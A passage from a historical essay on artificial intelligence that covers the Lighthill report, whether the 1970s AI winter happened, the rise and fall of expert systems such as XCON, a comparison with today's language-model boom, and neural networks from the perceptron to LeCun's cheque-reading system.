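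Lighthill's main technical argument was that programs worked well when their makers had built in a great deal of human knowledge about one narrow subject, but attempts at a general program failed because of the combinatorial explosion. He used chess as a test case because computer manufacturers had invested heavily in it. After 25 years, the best programs played about as well as a good English club player, and he credited most of that to the people who had written the formula for judging positions.

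Lighthill added a postscript on SHRDLU because several researchers had told him that it had restored their faith. He admired it greatly, but it needed a large computer and very sophisticated programming to hold a slow conversation about a few blocks. He expected the combinatorial explosion to prevent anyone from extending the method to a much wider world.

Lighthill himself also called the survey "highly personal". He spent about two months on it, and he relayed a theory that men build robots to make up for being unable to give birth. He consulted about fifty people, though, including Minsky, McCarthy and Winograd. Some of his correspondents were still making large claims in 1972, including that an all-purpose machine intelligence was possible in the 1980s.

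Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, objected in the same volume that category B had its own aim of finding the general principles behind intelligent behaviour. He suggested that the B should stand for basic research. McCarthy made the same objection, and added that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the start and had developed heuristics to deal with it. He also thought Lighthill was wrong about chess. Experiments had shown that programs usually erred because they had failed to examine a line of play, and less often because they had misjudged a position. But McCarthy conceded that the field had been "only moderately successful" so far, and complained that AI researchers too often got a computer to do something new and published the fact without explaining how the program worked.

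Lighthill's forecasts have a mixed record. He was right that general-purpose systems able to learn from a large store of knowledge would not arrive in the twentieth century. He was too pessimistic about speech recognition. He thought large sums spent on it had been "wholly wasted", but IBM's statistical method soon proved him wrong. Martin Lam, a former civil servant who checked the survey against later events, concluded in *Lighthill 17 years on* (1990) that it was probably more right than wrong.

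The survey may not have been fully independent. Jon Agar, a historian who worked through Lighthill's papers, found that the Research Council had given Lighthill a preliminary steer. Agar's *What is science for?* (2020) also points to Lighthill's lifelong belief that the best research stays close to practical problems, so he may have needed little steering. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) calls the steer "quite a strong" one, but takes this from Agar. Haigh makes the stronger claim that the Council commissioned the survey specifically to justify withdrawing money from the Edinburgh laboratory of Donald Michie, Britain's best-known AI researcher.

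### How deep the British cuts went

In the standard account, the Lighthill report ended most British funding for AI and helped to start an international winter that lasted from 1974 to 1980. Alan Bundy, who joined Edinburgh as a young researcher in 1971, remembers a drastic reduction in funding in Britain and across the world in *The Lighthill Report on Artificial Intelligence* (Bundy, 2019).

The survey contains no costed recommendations, and the Council removed Lighthill's comments on particular British projects before publishing it. According to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, the government used the survey as the basis for ending support for AI at all but two universities. Britain had only two main AI groups at the time, at Edinburgh and Sussex. If those were the two that kept their support, the decision spared most of the field.

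Lam thought that the survey's reputation did more damage than its contents, particularly among the many people who had never read it. He compared research funding boards to a jury he had once served on. Members who were unsure tended to adopt the first strong opinion, and after 1973 the strong opinion about AI was that Lighthill had condemned it. He dated the recovery to the early 1980s, when Japan announced a large AI programme and Britain responded with one of its own.

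Edinburgh's history is harder to interpret. The university created a Department of Artificial Intelligence in 1974, the year after Lighthill's report, and moved Michie into a separate research unit. Williams (2024), in a history of AI at Edinburgh, calls these years lean and says the department had only four academic staff by 1979. Lighthill, however, claimed in a 1982 letter, cited by Agar, that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish by allowing the university to sideline Michie. He was defending his own work, and a month before the letter two other reviewers had recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities, which does not suggest a flourishing department. British AI clearly had a bad decade, but none of these accounts gives yearly spending before and after 1973, so the size of the cut remains unknown.

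### Whether the winter was international

The supposed cause in the United States was a change in the law. During the 1960s the military research agency ARPA had given large sums to a few AI laboratories, mainly at MIT and Stanford, without formal competition or fixed goals. Haigh writes that in 1973 Congress barred the agency from funding work not directly related to military needs. Senator Mike Mansfield had already secured a law in 1969 that placed a similar restriction on all military research. American laboratories had reason to worry before Lighthill began his survey, so his report can't have been the original cause of their difficulties.

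Histories of the field differ on when the bad period was, and on whether there was one. The textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig describes a "dose of reality" from 1966 to 1973, brought on by the ALPAC report, the Lighthill report and a critical book on neural networks. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who also wrote a history of the field, called roughly 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes", as Muehlhauser reports. Nilsson accepted that the new law and the Lighthill report had made basic research harder to fund, but he wrote that the promise of applications had kept overall funding steady. His boom covers most of the winter in the standard account. Haigh suspects that the dates 1974 to 1980 became fixed more through online summaries such as Wikipedia's than through scholarly work.

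Haigh's own evidence comes from SIGART, the special interest group for AI within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). It had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978. Membership grew about 23 percent a year during the supposed winter, compared with about 19 percent a year in the four years before it. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. By these figures, SIGART's share of ACM members rose from at most one in 40 to one in 11. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also appeared more often in print throughout the 1970s. Growth in its use had stalled in the mid-1960s, which people usually remember as a golden age. The field's main international conference drew nearly 1,000 people in 1977, and in 1979 American researchers founded a national association for AI.

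These numbers measure interest in AI, which took little commitment. Joining SIGART did not require a research post or a grant, and many members worked in other fields and only thought AI might be relevant to their work. Hostile books such as Dreyfus's *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) added to the mentions in print. Stanford or MIT could have lost half its military funding without changing either count, so Haigh's figures are compatible with serious hardship at the leading laboratories, as he accepts.

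This evidence is hard to reconcile with a winter across the whole field, meaning a joint fall in funding, commercial interest and reputation. AI had hardly any commercial interest to lose in 1973. Its reputation fell badly with the British scientific establishment, but thousands of people elsewhere were joining the field. The best testimony on funding comes from Nilsson, who would have noticed a collapse because he worked at SRI, a Californian institute with one of the leading AI laboratories. On the present evidence, Britain had a local slump, a few American laboratories had to accept stricter terms, and the international winter of 1974 to 1980 probably didn't happen, though yearly figures for American spending on AI could overturn this judgment. A forecaster who counts this period as a winter would have two winters to work from instead of one.

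## Expert systems, 1965 to the 1990s

Lighthill had observed that AI programs worked best when their makers built in a great deal of human knowledge about one narrow subject. He meant this as a criticism, but Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor who had studied under Herbert Simon, was already building programs this way. These programs, called expert systems, apply a specialist's knowledge, usually written as if-then rules, to one kind of problem. In the 1980s they gave AI its first large commercial market, and the collapse of that market began the AI winter that hardly anyone disputes.

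### How the rules work

An expert system keeps its rules separate from the inference engine, the general program that decides which rule to apply. The engine compares the rules with the known facts, applies one that fits, records the new facts, and repeats this until no rule fits.

Suppose a customer orders a computer and a disk drive, and the computer's cabinet is already full. Four rules, much simpler than real ones, are enough to complete the order:

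1. If a disk drive has no controller, add a controller.
2. If a controller has no slot and a cabinet has a free slot, put the controller there.
3. If a controller has no slot and every cabinet is full, add another cabinet.
4. If a disk drive has no cable and its controller is in a slot, add a cable and connect the two.

| Step | Facts that matter | Rule applied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The drive has no controller | 1 | The order gains a controller |
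| 2 | The controller has no slot and the cabinet is full | 3 | The order gains a second cabinet |
| 3 | The controller has no slot and the new cabinet has room | 2 | The controller goes into the new cabinet |
| 4 | The controller is in a slot and the drive has no cable | 4 | A cable connects the drive |

The order now includes three items that the customer forgot. The facts at each step determined which rule the engine used, so no programmer had to specify the order 1, 3, 2, 4. A programmer can therefore add a rule without rewriting the rest, at least while there are few enough rules for one person to foresee how they will interact.

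Working from facts to conclusions in this way is called forward chaining. Backward chaining starts with a possible conclusion and looks for rules that would establish it, as the Logic Theorist did with theorems. It suits diagnosis, because the program can test one suspected illness at a time and ask only for the facts it needs.

### From chemistry and medicine to business

Feigenbaum's first expert system, DENDRAL, dates from 1965. He developed it with the geneticist Joshua Lederberg to work out the structure of a chemical compound from its formula and the readings of a mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks up molecules and weighs the pieces. In the 1970s Feigenbaum's group built MYCIN, which diagnosed blood infections.

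Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how the group collected its rules. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed specialists, drafted rules and ran them on test cases. When the program made a mistake, the engineer followed the chain of rules back to the error and asked the specialist what to change. Feigenbaum claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a skilled professional.

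MYCIN never entered routine hospital use. In *Implications for AI Research* (2026), the AI researcher Ted Senator points out that diagnosis is a small part of a doctor's job, so even a program that solved it would not have helped doctors much. MYCIN's commercial importance came from its inference engine. The Stanford group removed the medical rules and called what remained EMYCIN, an empty "shell" that other people could fill with rules about their own subjects.

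### XCON

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a maker of minicomputers, provided the best evidence that expert systems could save money. DEC let customers choose from about 400 components for its VAX-11/780, so most of the VAX-11/780 computers it sold were one of a kind. A typical one had about 90 components, including cabinets and cables. Customers often left out something essential or chose parts that would not work together. DEC's technical editors checked the orders and wrote assembly instructions, but they could not keep up, and several attempts to automate the work with conventional software had failed.

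John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University visited DEC in December 1978 and proposed a rule-based program. The manager in charge was too doubtful to fund it, as McDermott recalls in *The Formative Years*, so McDermott built a prototype first. It had about 250 rules and could handle simple orders when he demonstrated it in April 1979. DEC then agreed to support the work. Over the next five months, DEC's specialists pointed out mistakes, McDermott wrote rules to correct them, and the program grew to about 750 rules. He was surprised that special cases required twice as much knowledge as the basic task.

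That autumn DEC tested the program on 50 recent orders. Six experts checked the results and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. They thought the program would probably do better than the human editors, whose attention sometimes lapsed. DEC put it into regular use in January 1980. McDermott called the program R1, and DEC called it XCON.

*R1* (McDermott, 1980) reports that XCON had 772 rules in June 1980. Of these, 480 concerned configuration, and the rest held the general knowledge the program needed to use those 480. Histories often say that XCON started with 480 rules, which leaves out the general ones.

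XCON avoided the combinatorial explosion that had stopped general reasoning programs. An order took about 1,000 steps, and on average three different rules could apply after each one. A blind search would have had 3^1000 possible sequences to consider, a number with 478 digits. But McDermott's rules described each situation so precisely that the program could almost always select an acceptable next step. It had to try alternatives in only one part of the task, placing modules along a data channel. An average order took two and a half minutes of computing.

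McDermott admits he was lucky in his choice of task. He and DEC nearly started with an older range of computers, the PDP-11, which had more than ten times as many components and vaguer constraints on how they fitted together. He thinks that if they had, DEC would probably never have adopted the program.

### Why few companies could copy it

DEC estimated that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. The company had a reason to publicise this success, because it sold computers to AI laboratories and wanted to sell AI software. Even if the saving was real, it depended on work that continued long after delivery.

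Stephen Polit's *R1 And Beyond* describes that work from inside DEC. The company soon found that it could not just run XCON as Carnegie Mellon had delivered it, because someone had to correct the rules and add new ones as the products changed. DEC assigned the job to a group of engineers, most of whom had little experience of AI and none of whom knew the programming language. They needed about a year and a good deal of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could take over. By then XCON had about 1,000 rules, and within a few more years it had 2,500. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of any expert system.

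DEC set up a programme to train people for it, with a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. By 1989, according to Haigh, the company had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems.

A rough calculation suggests why this made sense for DEC but not for most companies. Assuming each of the 59 cost $100,000 a year, the total was $5.9 million, or about 15 percent of the claimed saving. A company with products as varied as DEC's but a tenth of the orders might save $4 million a year. Its rules would need almost as much upkeep, because upkeep depends much more on how many products there are and how often they change than on how many the company sells, so it would lose nearly $2 million a year.

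Few companies had DEC's ties to university AI laboratories either. DEC was the laboratories' main supplier of computers in the 1970s, and its engineers worked with them throughout the decade. A company without those ties had to hire from a small pool of specialists whose wages were rising fast. Haigh notes the irony that firms bought software to replace experts and then had to employ new experts to maintain it.

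Smaller systems were easier to justify. By 1988, according to a textbook passage that Muehlhauser quotes, the chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and another 500 in development, and was saving about $10 million a year. That averages $100,000 for each system in use, which could be worthwhile if one employee looked after it part-time, but is far less than the savings in the XCON story that textbooks and magazines kept repeating.

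### The boom

XCON became widely known just as companies and governments were looking for the next important use of computers. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, according to the same textbook, though its figures include robots and vision systems. Senator gives a typical estimate of about $1 billion invested in 1985. Peter Hart, who co-founded the expert systems company Syntelligence, remembered that a new firm seemed to appear every week. Feigenbaum co-founded three firms, and McDermott started the Carnegie Group.

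Many of these firms sold shells. Others sold Lisp machines, expensive workstations designed to run McCarthy's programming language efficiently. Symbolics and Lisp Machine Incorporated came out of MIT's AI laboratory. Texas Instruments and Xerox also sold them.

In 1981 Japan's government announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. Historians usually put its cost at a little over 50 billion yen, or several hundred million dollars. Feigenbaum warned Americans that Japan would overtake them in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles, and called for a national programme on the scale of the space shuttle.

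In 1983 the American military research agency, by then called DARPA, began the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent roughly $1 billion over ten years. DARPA promised Congress military applications, including a self-driving vehicle. The plan assumed that discovery in expert systems, language understanding and computer vision had gone far enough for large-scale implementation once hardware improved.

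An American research consortium founded in response to Japan supported a still more ambitious project, Cyc. Doug Lenat, who led Cyc, wanted to write down enough everyday knowledge for a computer to learn the rest by reading, and estimated that this would take 2,000 person-years. Haigh writes that Lenat received 400 researchers and more than $500 million, but these figures seem more likely to be for the whole consortium.

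Expectations were narrower than in the 1960s. Muehlhauser concludes that most of the excitement was about profitable programs for specialised tasks. In a large collection of published forecasts, he found only three individual predictions of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992. Some researchers were also publicly sceptical at the time. According to a 1984 article in Fortune, Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank, a Yale professor, said that expert systems relied largely on twenty-year-old techniques that cheaper computers had made practical.

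### The 1984 panel

That summer, a panel at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in Austin, Texas, discussed whether the boom would end badly. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records the discussion. Drew McDermott of Yale chaired the panel, which also included XCON's John McDermott.

Drew McDermott asked the audience to imagine a worst case five years ahead. Strategic Computing would collapse because its vehicles failed to move, the Fifth Generation would lead nowhere, every start-up would fail, and large companies would lose interest. Nobody would fund anything connected with AI, so researchers would rename their projects. He said some people called this the "AI Winter", a play on the nuclear winter that scientists feared after an atomic war. He did not think this scenario, or even a milder version, was very likely.

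Schank described how it might happen. Large companies had set up AI groups so quickly that many members had little training beyond reading a book. These groups would produce less than their employers expected, and company presidents would complain to senior officials at the Department of Defense, who controlled much of the research money. He also said a DARPA official had told him the agency had more research money than researchers to spend it on.

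Ron Ohlander, who was at DARPA, expected some companies to fail but thought government funding would continue and probably grow. John McDermott questioned whether disappointed customers would abandon AI. He argued that someone who wanted a perfect program and got a useful one would have a better idea of what the technology could do.

Four years after XCON went into service, a member of the audience asked for examples of other expert systems in successful use. John McDermott, one of the best-informed people in the field, named three at other companies, including the Drilling Advisor, but could not say how much their owners used them or what they saved. He was surer only about a few newer systems at DEC.

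Some successes may have stayed secret. *AI memories*, a personal recollection, recounts that a man from United Airlines told a small conference in 1984 that the airline's pricing system was gaining it more than $100 million a year. The writer assumed the man had misspoken, and says that United did not allow the subject to be discussed publicly again for a long time. This is hearsay, but a company with such a system would have had good reason to keep it secret. The start-up Teknowledge, by contrast, usually demonstrated its software with a program of about 40 rules that chose a wine.

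### The bust

Lisp machines lost their advantage to cheaper, general-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun and Apollo. These companies sold to engineers and scientists of every kind, and the makers of Lisp machines could not keep up with competitors that had so many more customers. Programmers also began writing expert systems in ordinary languages such as C, so buyers no longer needed a Lisp machine to run them.

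Expert system shells came without rules, and collecting and writing the rules was most of the cost of an expert system. Customers wanted finished products for their own industries. Many also found that expert systems were unreliable on cases just outside their rules, could not learn, and were expensive to maintain.

The best-known start-ups took a long time to disappear. The British firm Logica bought the Carnegie Group in 1998, and Inference Corporation found a buyer in 1999. Teknowledge closed between 2007 and 2010, and IntelliCorp sold its assets in 2019. New companies suffered sooner because investors no longer wanted to back them.

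DARPA's work on speech recognition went well, but other parts of Strategic Computing disappointed, and the Reagan administration's budget cuts reduced funding. The agency abandoned its self-driving vehicle project at the end of 1987 and later moved its computing research towards high-speed numerical calculation.

AI's reputation fell too. Besides the drop in conference attendance from 1986 to about 1999, Haigh cites the frequency of two phrases in a large collection of printed English. "Expert system" was as common as "artificial intelligence" in the late 1980s, but both became much rarer in the 1990s, and by 2010 "artificial intelligence" appeared less than a third as often as at its peak. No AI researcher won the Turing Award between 1995 and 2010.

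Funding, commercial interest and reputation therefore fell together, which makes this period a winter by the strict definition and a much clearer case than the 1970s. The evidence comes mainly from the United States and Britain, and in South Korea AI funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

Historians disagree about when the AI winter that followed the expert systems boom ended. Senator dates it from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s, when statistical learning was starting to be used outside the laboratory, while Haigh counts two decades. The shorter period fits the recovery of research ideas, but the name "AI" took longer to recover, which fits Haigh's count. A forecaster using this winter to estimate how long winters last could therefore get about seven years or about twenty, depending on which recovery they measure.

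The causes are also disputed. Wilson (2025), in *NLP Meets the World*, summarises three proposed by the computer scientist James Hendler. The first is that cuts in American research funding in the 1970s took five to ten years to have their effect. This is hard to reconcile with Nilsson's recollection that overall funding held steady in those years, or with DARPA's spending from 1983. The second, that cheap hardware upset the established order in AI research, fits the fate of the Lisp machine better. The third is that researchers "disowned" expert systems and turned to problems on which they had made less progress.

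### Why databases succeeded

Relational databases make a useful comparison because companies began selling them in the same years. A relational database stores information in tables, and users describe what they want, such as all customers in Ohio with unpaid bills, without specifying how to find it. As Haigh points out, relational databases started much as expert systems did. Many people considered the idea impractical, researchers in universities and industry built impressive prototypes, and start-ups with close university connections sold the software. Their inventor won a Turing Award, as Feigenbaum later did. But relational databases became standard in large organisations, and one of the start-ups, Oracle, became one of the world's most successful companies.

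Haigh attributes the difference to skills, since most companies struggled to build the expertise that expert systems demanded. The contents mattered too. A database is also empty when a company buys it, but the company already has orders, payrolls and customer lists to put in it, and its clerks update them as part of their normal work. For an expert system, someone had to interview experts, turn their knowledge into rules and repeat the process whenever the business changed.

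Demand for databases was also broader than demand for expert systems, because every large organisation keeps records but only some have a bottleneck that a few hundred rules can remove. Senator adds that many business processes, such as an airline reservation, pass through several people over several days. The database that holds the reservation is then the central technology, and an expert system is useful only if it works closely with that database, but many early expert systems were separate programs on separate machines.

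### What survived

Oracle and other database companies eventually built rule processing into their own products. NASA's rule-based tool CLIPS dates from the mid-1980s and drew on Inference Corporation's software. Expert system shells also became available for personal computers. Haigh finds the same approach in the "business logic" of the 1990s and in network security, where rules determine which traffic to block. Cyc moved to a private company in 1994 and has grown to 30 million rules, but has not achieved Lenat's original aim.

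Senator's counts of conference papers suggest that companies kept installing expert systems after researchers had lost interest in them. In 1989 AAAI started a second conference that accepted only applications already in use. The word "expert" appeared in the titles of 22 of its 92 papers from 1989 to 1992 (24 percent) and 15 of 67 from 1993 to 1996 (22 percent). During the same years, the phrase "expert system" disappeared from titles at the main research conference. These numbers are small, and the applications conference itself was shrinking.

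The four dates depend on whether they describe the method or XCON.

| | Idea | Convincing demonstration | First sustained use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert systems in general | 1965 | Mid-1970s | 1980 | Perhaps the late 1980s in large American companies |
| XCON at DEC | 1978 | 1979 | 1980 | Does not apply |

The first date is when work on DENDRAL began, a few years before publication. The third date is for XCON, the first commercial success, but it could be earlier because some chemists used DENDRAL in their research during the 1970s. Counting from 1965, expert systems took 15 years to reach sustained use, the same as rule-based translation. XCON itself took just over one year, because the method already existed and DEC had a well-defined job for it.

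The date when expert systems reached wide use is the most uncertain. The textbook that Muehlhauser quotes says that by 1988 nearly every major American corporation had an AI group and was "either using or investigating expert systems". That includes corporations that were only investigating them, so the share that routinely relied on one could have been above or below a quarter. The share among companies of all sizes was probably far lower. If rules inside databases and other business software count, expert systems may have reached wide use later, under names that nobody was tracking.

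### Senator's comparison with language models

Senator sees a similar pattern in the current boom in large language models. He counted the paper titles at AAAI's main conference that mentioned these models and found one in 2022, two in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025. At the first conference, in 1980, eight titles contained the word "expert". The conference now publishes thousands of papers, so 264 is probably less than a tenth of the total. The counts from the 1980s also miss much of the work on expert systems. In 1982, 23 papers described applications, but only four of them used "expert" in the title. The counts are better evidence of how quickly interest in language models rose than of how the two booms compare in size.

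The difference in money is clearer. Senator cites more than $252 billion of corporate investment in AI in 2024, compared with the $1 billion of 1985. Adjusting for inflation would roughly triple the earlier figure, but the present boom would still be more than eighty times larger. The two totals don't cover the same kinds of spending, but no plausible adjustment would close the gap.

He describes three ways in which a boom can end:

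- **Disillusionment**: the technology fails to meet inflated expectations, funding dries up and people avoid its name. He puts expert systems here.
- **Realism**: enthusiasm subsides gradually as users learn what the technology can do, and it becomes one component of larger systems.
- **Explosion**: the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as the internet did.

Senator hopes for the second ending and considers it far more likely than either extreme outcome, but he gives no probabilities or dates. His categories also overlap. Expert systems left investors disillusioned, but the technique became a component of larger systems, much as in his second ending. The internet reached the third ending after a stock market crash. A forecaster would have to specify whether the prediction concerned share prices, research budgets or use, because each could turn out differently.

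The machines that language models need are specialised, as Lisp machines were in the 1980s, but they come from some of the world's richest companies and fit into ordinary computing systems. Manufacturers produced Lisp machines in small numbers and sold them mainly to research laboratories.

A more important difference is that language models learn from text people have already written, so nobody has to interview specialists and write rules, the work that made most expert systems too expensive. The disadvantage is that the models' knowledge is spread across huge numbers of parameters that people can hardly interpret, whereas an engineer at DEC could find and correct the rule responsible when XCON left out a cable.

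## Neural networks, 1958 to 2016

Language models are neural networks, a family of methods older than expert systems. A neural network consists of many simple units joined by adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure changes the weights, example by example, until the outputs are mostly right. Researchers took up the idea in the 1950s, and most dropped it around 1970. Interest revived in the 1980s, and banks began using neural networks to read cheques in 1996, but by then most researchers were losing interest again. It became clear only after about 2010 that the same method worked for speech, photographs and translation.

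### The perceptron

In *The Perceptron* (1958), Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, described a learning machine with three kinds of unit. Sensory units respond to light. Each association unit receives signals from a random selection of sensory units and fires if their total reaches a threshold. Response units add up the signals from the association units, and the strongest response wins. The US Navy paid for the work. The hardware version, the Mark I, had a 400-pixel camera and eight outputs (Haigh, *Communications of the ACM*).

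In the 1958 design, association units that had just been active gained strength, which made the same response more likely the next time. The learning rule that became standard changes the weights only after a mistake:

new weight = old weight + (correct output − actual output) × input

Suppose a perceptron has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs is at least 1. Its task is to compute "exclusive-or", which means outputting 1 only when exactly one input is 1. Both weights start at 0.

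| Inputs | Weighted total | Output | Correct output | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 0 |

After three examples the weights are back where they started, and the machine will repeat this loop forever. If the task had been ordinary "or", the third output would have been correct and the machine would have finished learning.

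No other weights or threshold would work. Let the weights be w₁ and w₂ and the threshold be t. With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the output must be 0, so t must be greater than 0. Either input alone must produce a 1, so w₁ and w₂ must each be at least t, and their sum must be at least 2t. But both inputs together must produce a 0, so the sum must also be less than t, which is impossible because t is positive.

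An extra layer solves the problem. One middle unit fires if at least one input is on, and another fires if both are on. The output unit subtracts the second signal from the first, which leaves 1 only when exactly one input is on.

According to MIT Technology Review's *Teaching Machines to Understand Us* (2015), Rosenblatt predicted that perceptrons would soon greet people by name. But his scientific aim was to model the brain. Rosenblatt (1962) called the perceptron "first and foremost a brain model" and offered its principles to anyone who wanted to build a useful machine.

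### What Minsky and Papert proved

Rosenblatt's association units already formed a middle layer, so a perceptron with a suitable association unit could compute exclusive-or. But the learning rule adjusted only the last layer of weights, so suitable association units had to arise by chance or be designed by hand.

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert studied machines in which each of these fixed units receives signals from a limited number of points in a picture. They proved that such a machine can tell whether the number of black points is odd or even only if at least one unit receives signals from every point. They also proved that, to tell whether a figure is in one piece, the units must take in more and more points as the picture grows.

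They also proved that some tasks require extremely large weights. One example is a machine that decides whether a 400-point picture has an odd or even number of black points, using units that fire only when all their points are black. If its totals for odd and even pictures must differ by at least 1, some weight must be at least 2^399, a number with 121 digits.

None of these proofs shows that a network is useless if training can also adjust its middle layers. Minsky and Papert expected such extensions to be "sterile", but that was a judgment, and in 1969 nobody had an efficient way to train the middle layers. *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, a set of university course notes, contrasts the theorems with what people took from them. For example, a single layer provably can't compute exclusive-or, but people came to believe that no neural network can.

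MIT Technology Review writes that Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* killed interest in neural networks "at a stroke". The sociologist Mikel Olazaran argues that this reading took hold because supporters of the rival approach, based on symbols and logic, were establishing it and needed to justify its share of the resources. Papert later told the story as an ironic fairy tale in *One AI or Many?* (Daily Papert), casting himself and Minsky as huntsmen sent to kill a rival for the military's research money.

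The book probably hastened a decline that had other causes, including the lack of a training method, but it didn't end the research. Haigh notes that work on pattern recognition continued in engineering schools, outside what computer scientists called AI. The ALPAC report was about translation, and the Lighthill report's main targets were robots and general-purpose programs, although *A Brief History of AI* (Toosi, Saboury and colleagues, 2022) claims that both reports were mostly aimed at neural networks.

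### Training the middle layers

If a network with several layers gives a wrong answer, it is hard to tell which of its weights to blame. Backpropagation solves this problem in four steps:

1. Run an example through the network and record the value of every unit.
2. Measure the error in the output.
3. Work backwards from the output, one layer at a time, calculating how much a small change in each weight would change the error.
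4. Move every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and go on to the next example.

In a simple example, one input feeds one middle unit, which feeds one output, and each unit multiplies what it receives by a weight. The input is 1, the weights are 2 and 3, and the correct output is 5. The middle unit's value is 2 and the output is 6, which is too high by 1. A small increase in the second weight raises the output by twice that increase, because the middle unit's value is 2. A small increase in the first weight raises the output by three times that increase, because the second weight multiplies it by 3. The procedure lowers each weight in proportion to its effect, say the second by 0.10, to 2.90, and the first by 0.15, to 1.85. The output is now 5.365, and the error has fallen by almost two-thirds.

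Backpropagation also needs units whose output changes gradually. A perceptron's output jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, so a small change in a weight usually leaves the output unchanged and doesn't show which way to adjust the weight.

The efficiency comes from step 3, which reuses each layer's results to calculate the next layer's. A network with 60,000 weights would have to run 60,000 times for a single correction if the same information were found by changing one weight at a time.

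David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made backpropagation famous with a 1986 paper in *Nature*, but *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) traces the basic idea to control theory in the early 1960s. Its usefulness for learning became clear much later, partly because researchers had worried that training would get stuck at settings where every small change makes the error worse, even though much better settings exist elsewhere. In practice this rarely mattered, though in 1998 nobody could fully explain why.

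### From postcodes to cheques

Yann LeCun, a French engineer who joined Bell Labs in the late 1980s, applied backpropagation to handwriting recognition. Guinness World Records' *First neural network to identify handwritten characters* dates his network to 1989. Rosenblatt had already mentioned this application in interviews in 1958, and the US Postal Service had taken an early interest in his perceptrons. The Postal Service later supplied Bell Labs with handwritten postcodes for training.

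LeCun used a convolutional network, in which small detectors scan the whole image for features such as edges. A detector that covers 5 by 5 pixels uses the same 25 weights at all 784 positions where it fits in a 32-by-32 image. With separate weights for each position, the network would need 19,600 and would have to learn to detect an edge separately at each one. Later layers combine the edges into corners, loops and finally digits. Kunihiko Fukushima had proposed a similar layered design in Japan in 1980, as Toosi and colleagues note, but he trained it differently.

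Reading a cheque takes more than recognising digits. The Bell Labs system first looked for places where the amount might be, which is hard on business cheques because the layout varies. It cut each candidate into pieces of ink, and the network scored every piece and every plausible grouping of pieces as a possible character. The system then discarded sequences that could not be an amount of money and chose the best remaining one. If its confidence was too low, it passed the cheque to a clerk.

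That last step made the system commercially useful even though it was far from perfect. According to LeCun and colleagues, automatic reading became worthwhile for a bank once a machine could read half the cheques with errors on less than 1 percent. On a test of 646 machine-printed business cheques, their system read 82 percent correctly, made errors on 1 percent and rejected 17 percent. Its predecessor had rejected 31 percent, so the new version cut the clerks' work by almost half. The developers attributed the improvement partly to a larger network and more training data, and partly to better use of the rules for writing amounts.

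NCR, a maker of banking equipment, built the system into its cheque-reading machines, and several American banks began using them in June 1996. LeCun later estimated on his web page, without giving a date or source, that a system he had helped develop read 10 percent of all cheques written in the United States. Americans wrote roughly 40 billion cheques a year around 2000, so 10 percent would be about 11 million a day. The 1998 paper reports "several million" a day in one place and millions a month in another, which suggests that LeCun's estimate is for a later year. Even at 10 percent, the system would have been well below the 25 percent threshold for wide use.

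### Why the success stayed narrow

LeCun told MIT Technology Review that the project "kind of disappeared on the day of its biggest success". While his team was celebrating the launch of the machines, AT&T, which owned both Bell Labs and NCR, announced that it would split into three companies. The split left NCR and LeCun's research group in different companies. According to Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *The Oral History of AI*, he did not work on neural networks from 1996 to 2002 and spent part of that time on a format for compressing scanned documents.

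The split can explain why one team dispersed, but hardly why everyone else didn't adopt the method. Other researchers found backpropagation difficult to adapt to new problems. A colleague of LeCun's at Bell Labs had also devised the support vector machine, a way of classifying data that many researchers considered more mathematically elegant. Internet companies later used it for tasks such as blocking spam.

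Reading cheques was also an unusually suitable task. There are only ten digits, banks process huge numbers of cheques, and a clerk can deal with any the machine rejects. Few other problems came with so much labelled data, which was expensive to collect before the web grew large. The method did spread within character recognition. LeCun and colleagues report that by 1998 a large proportion of commercial systems for reading text used multilayer networks trained with backpropagation.

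Cheque readers stayed in use while the research behind them went out of fashion. IEEE Spectrum's *Facebook AI Director Yann LeCun on His Quest to Unleash Deep Learning* places the unfashionable period between the mid-1990s and the late 2000s. Bottou (2017), who helped develop the cheque reader, writes in *Foreword* that neural network research died a second time. This slump began several years after the expert systems market collapsed, and it affected researchers who mostly did not call their work AI.

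### The 2012 ImageNet contest

Hinton (by then at the University of Toronto), LeCun and Yoshua Bengio (at the University of Montreal) kept working on larger networks with more layers, an approach they called deep learning. Most researchers remained unconvinced. In early 2012, after a leading conference rejected a paper that claimed a record on a standard vision task, LeCun called the reviewers "clueless" in an angry letter.

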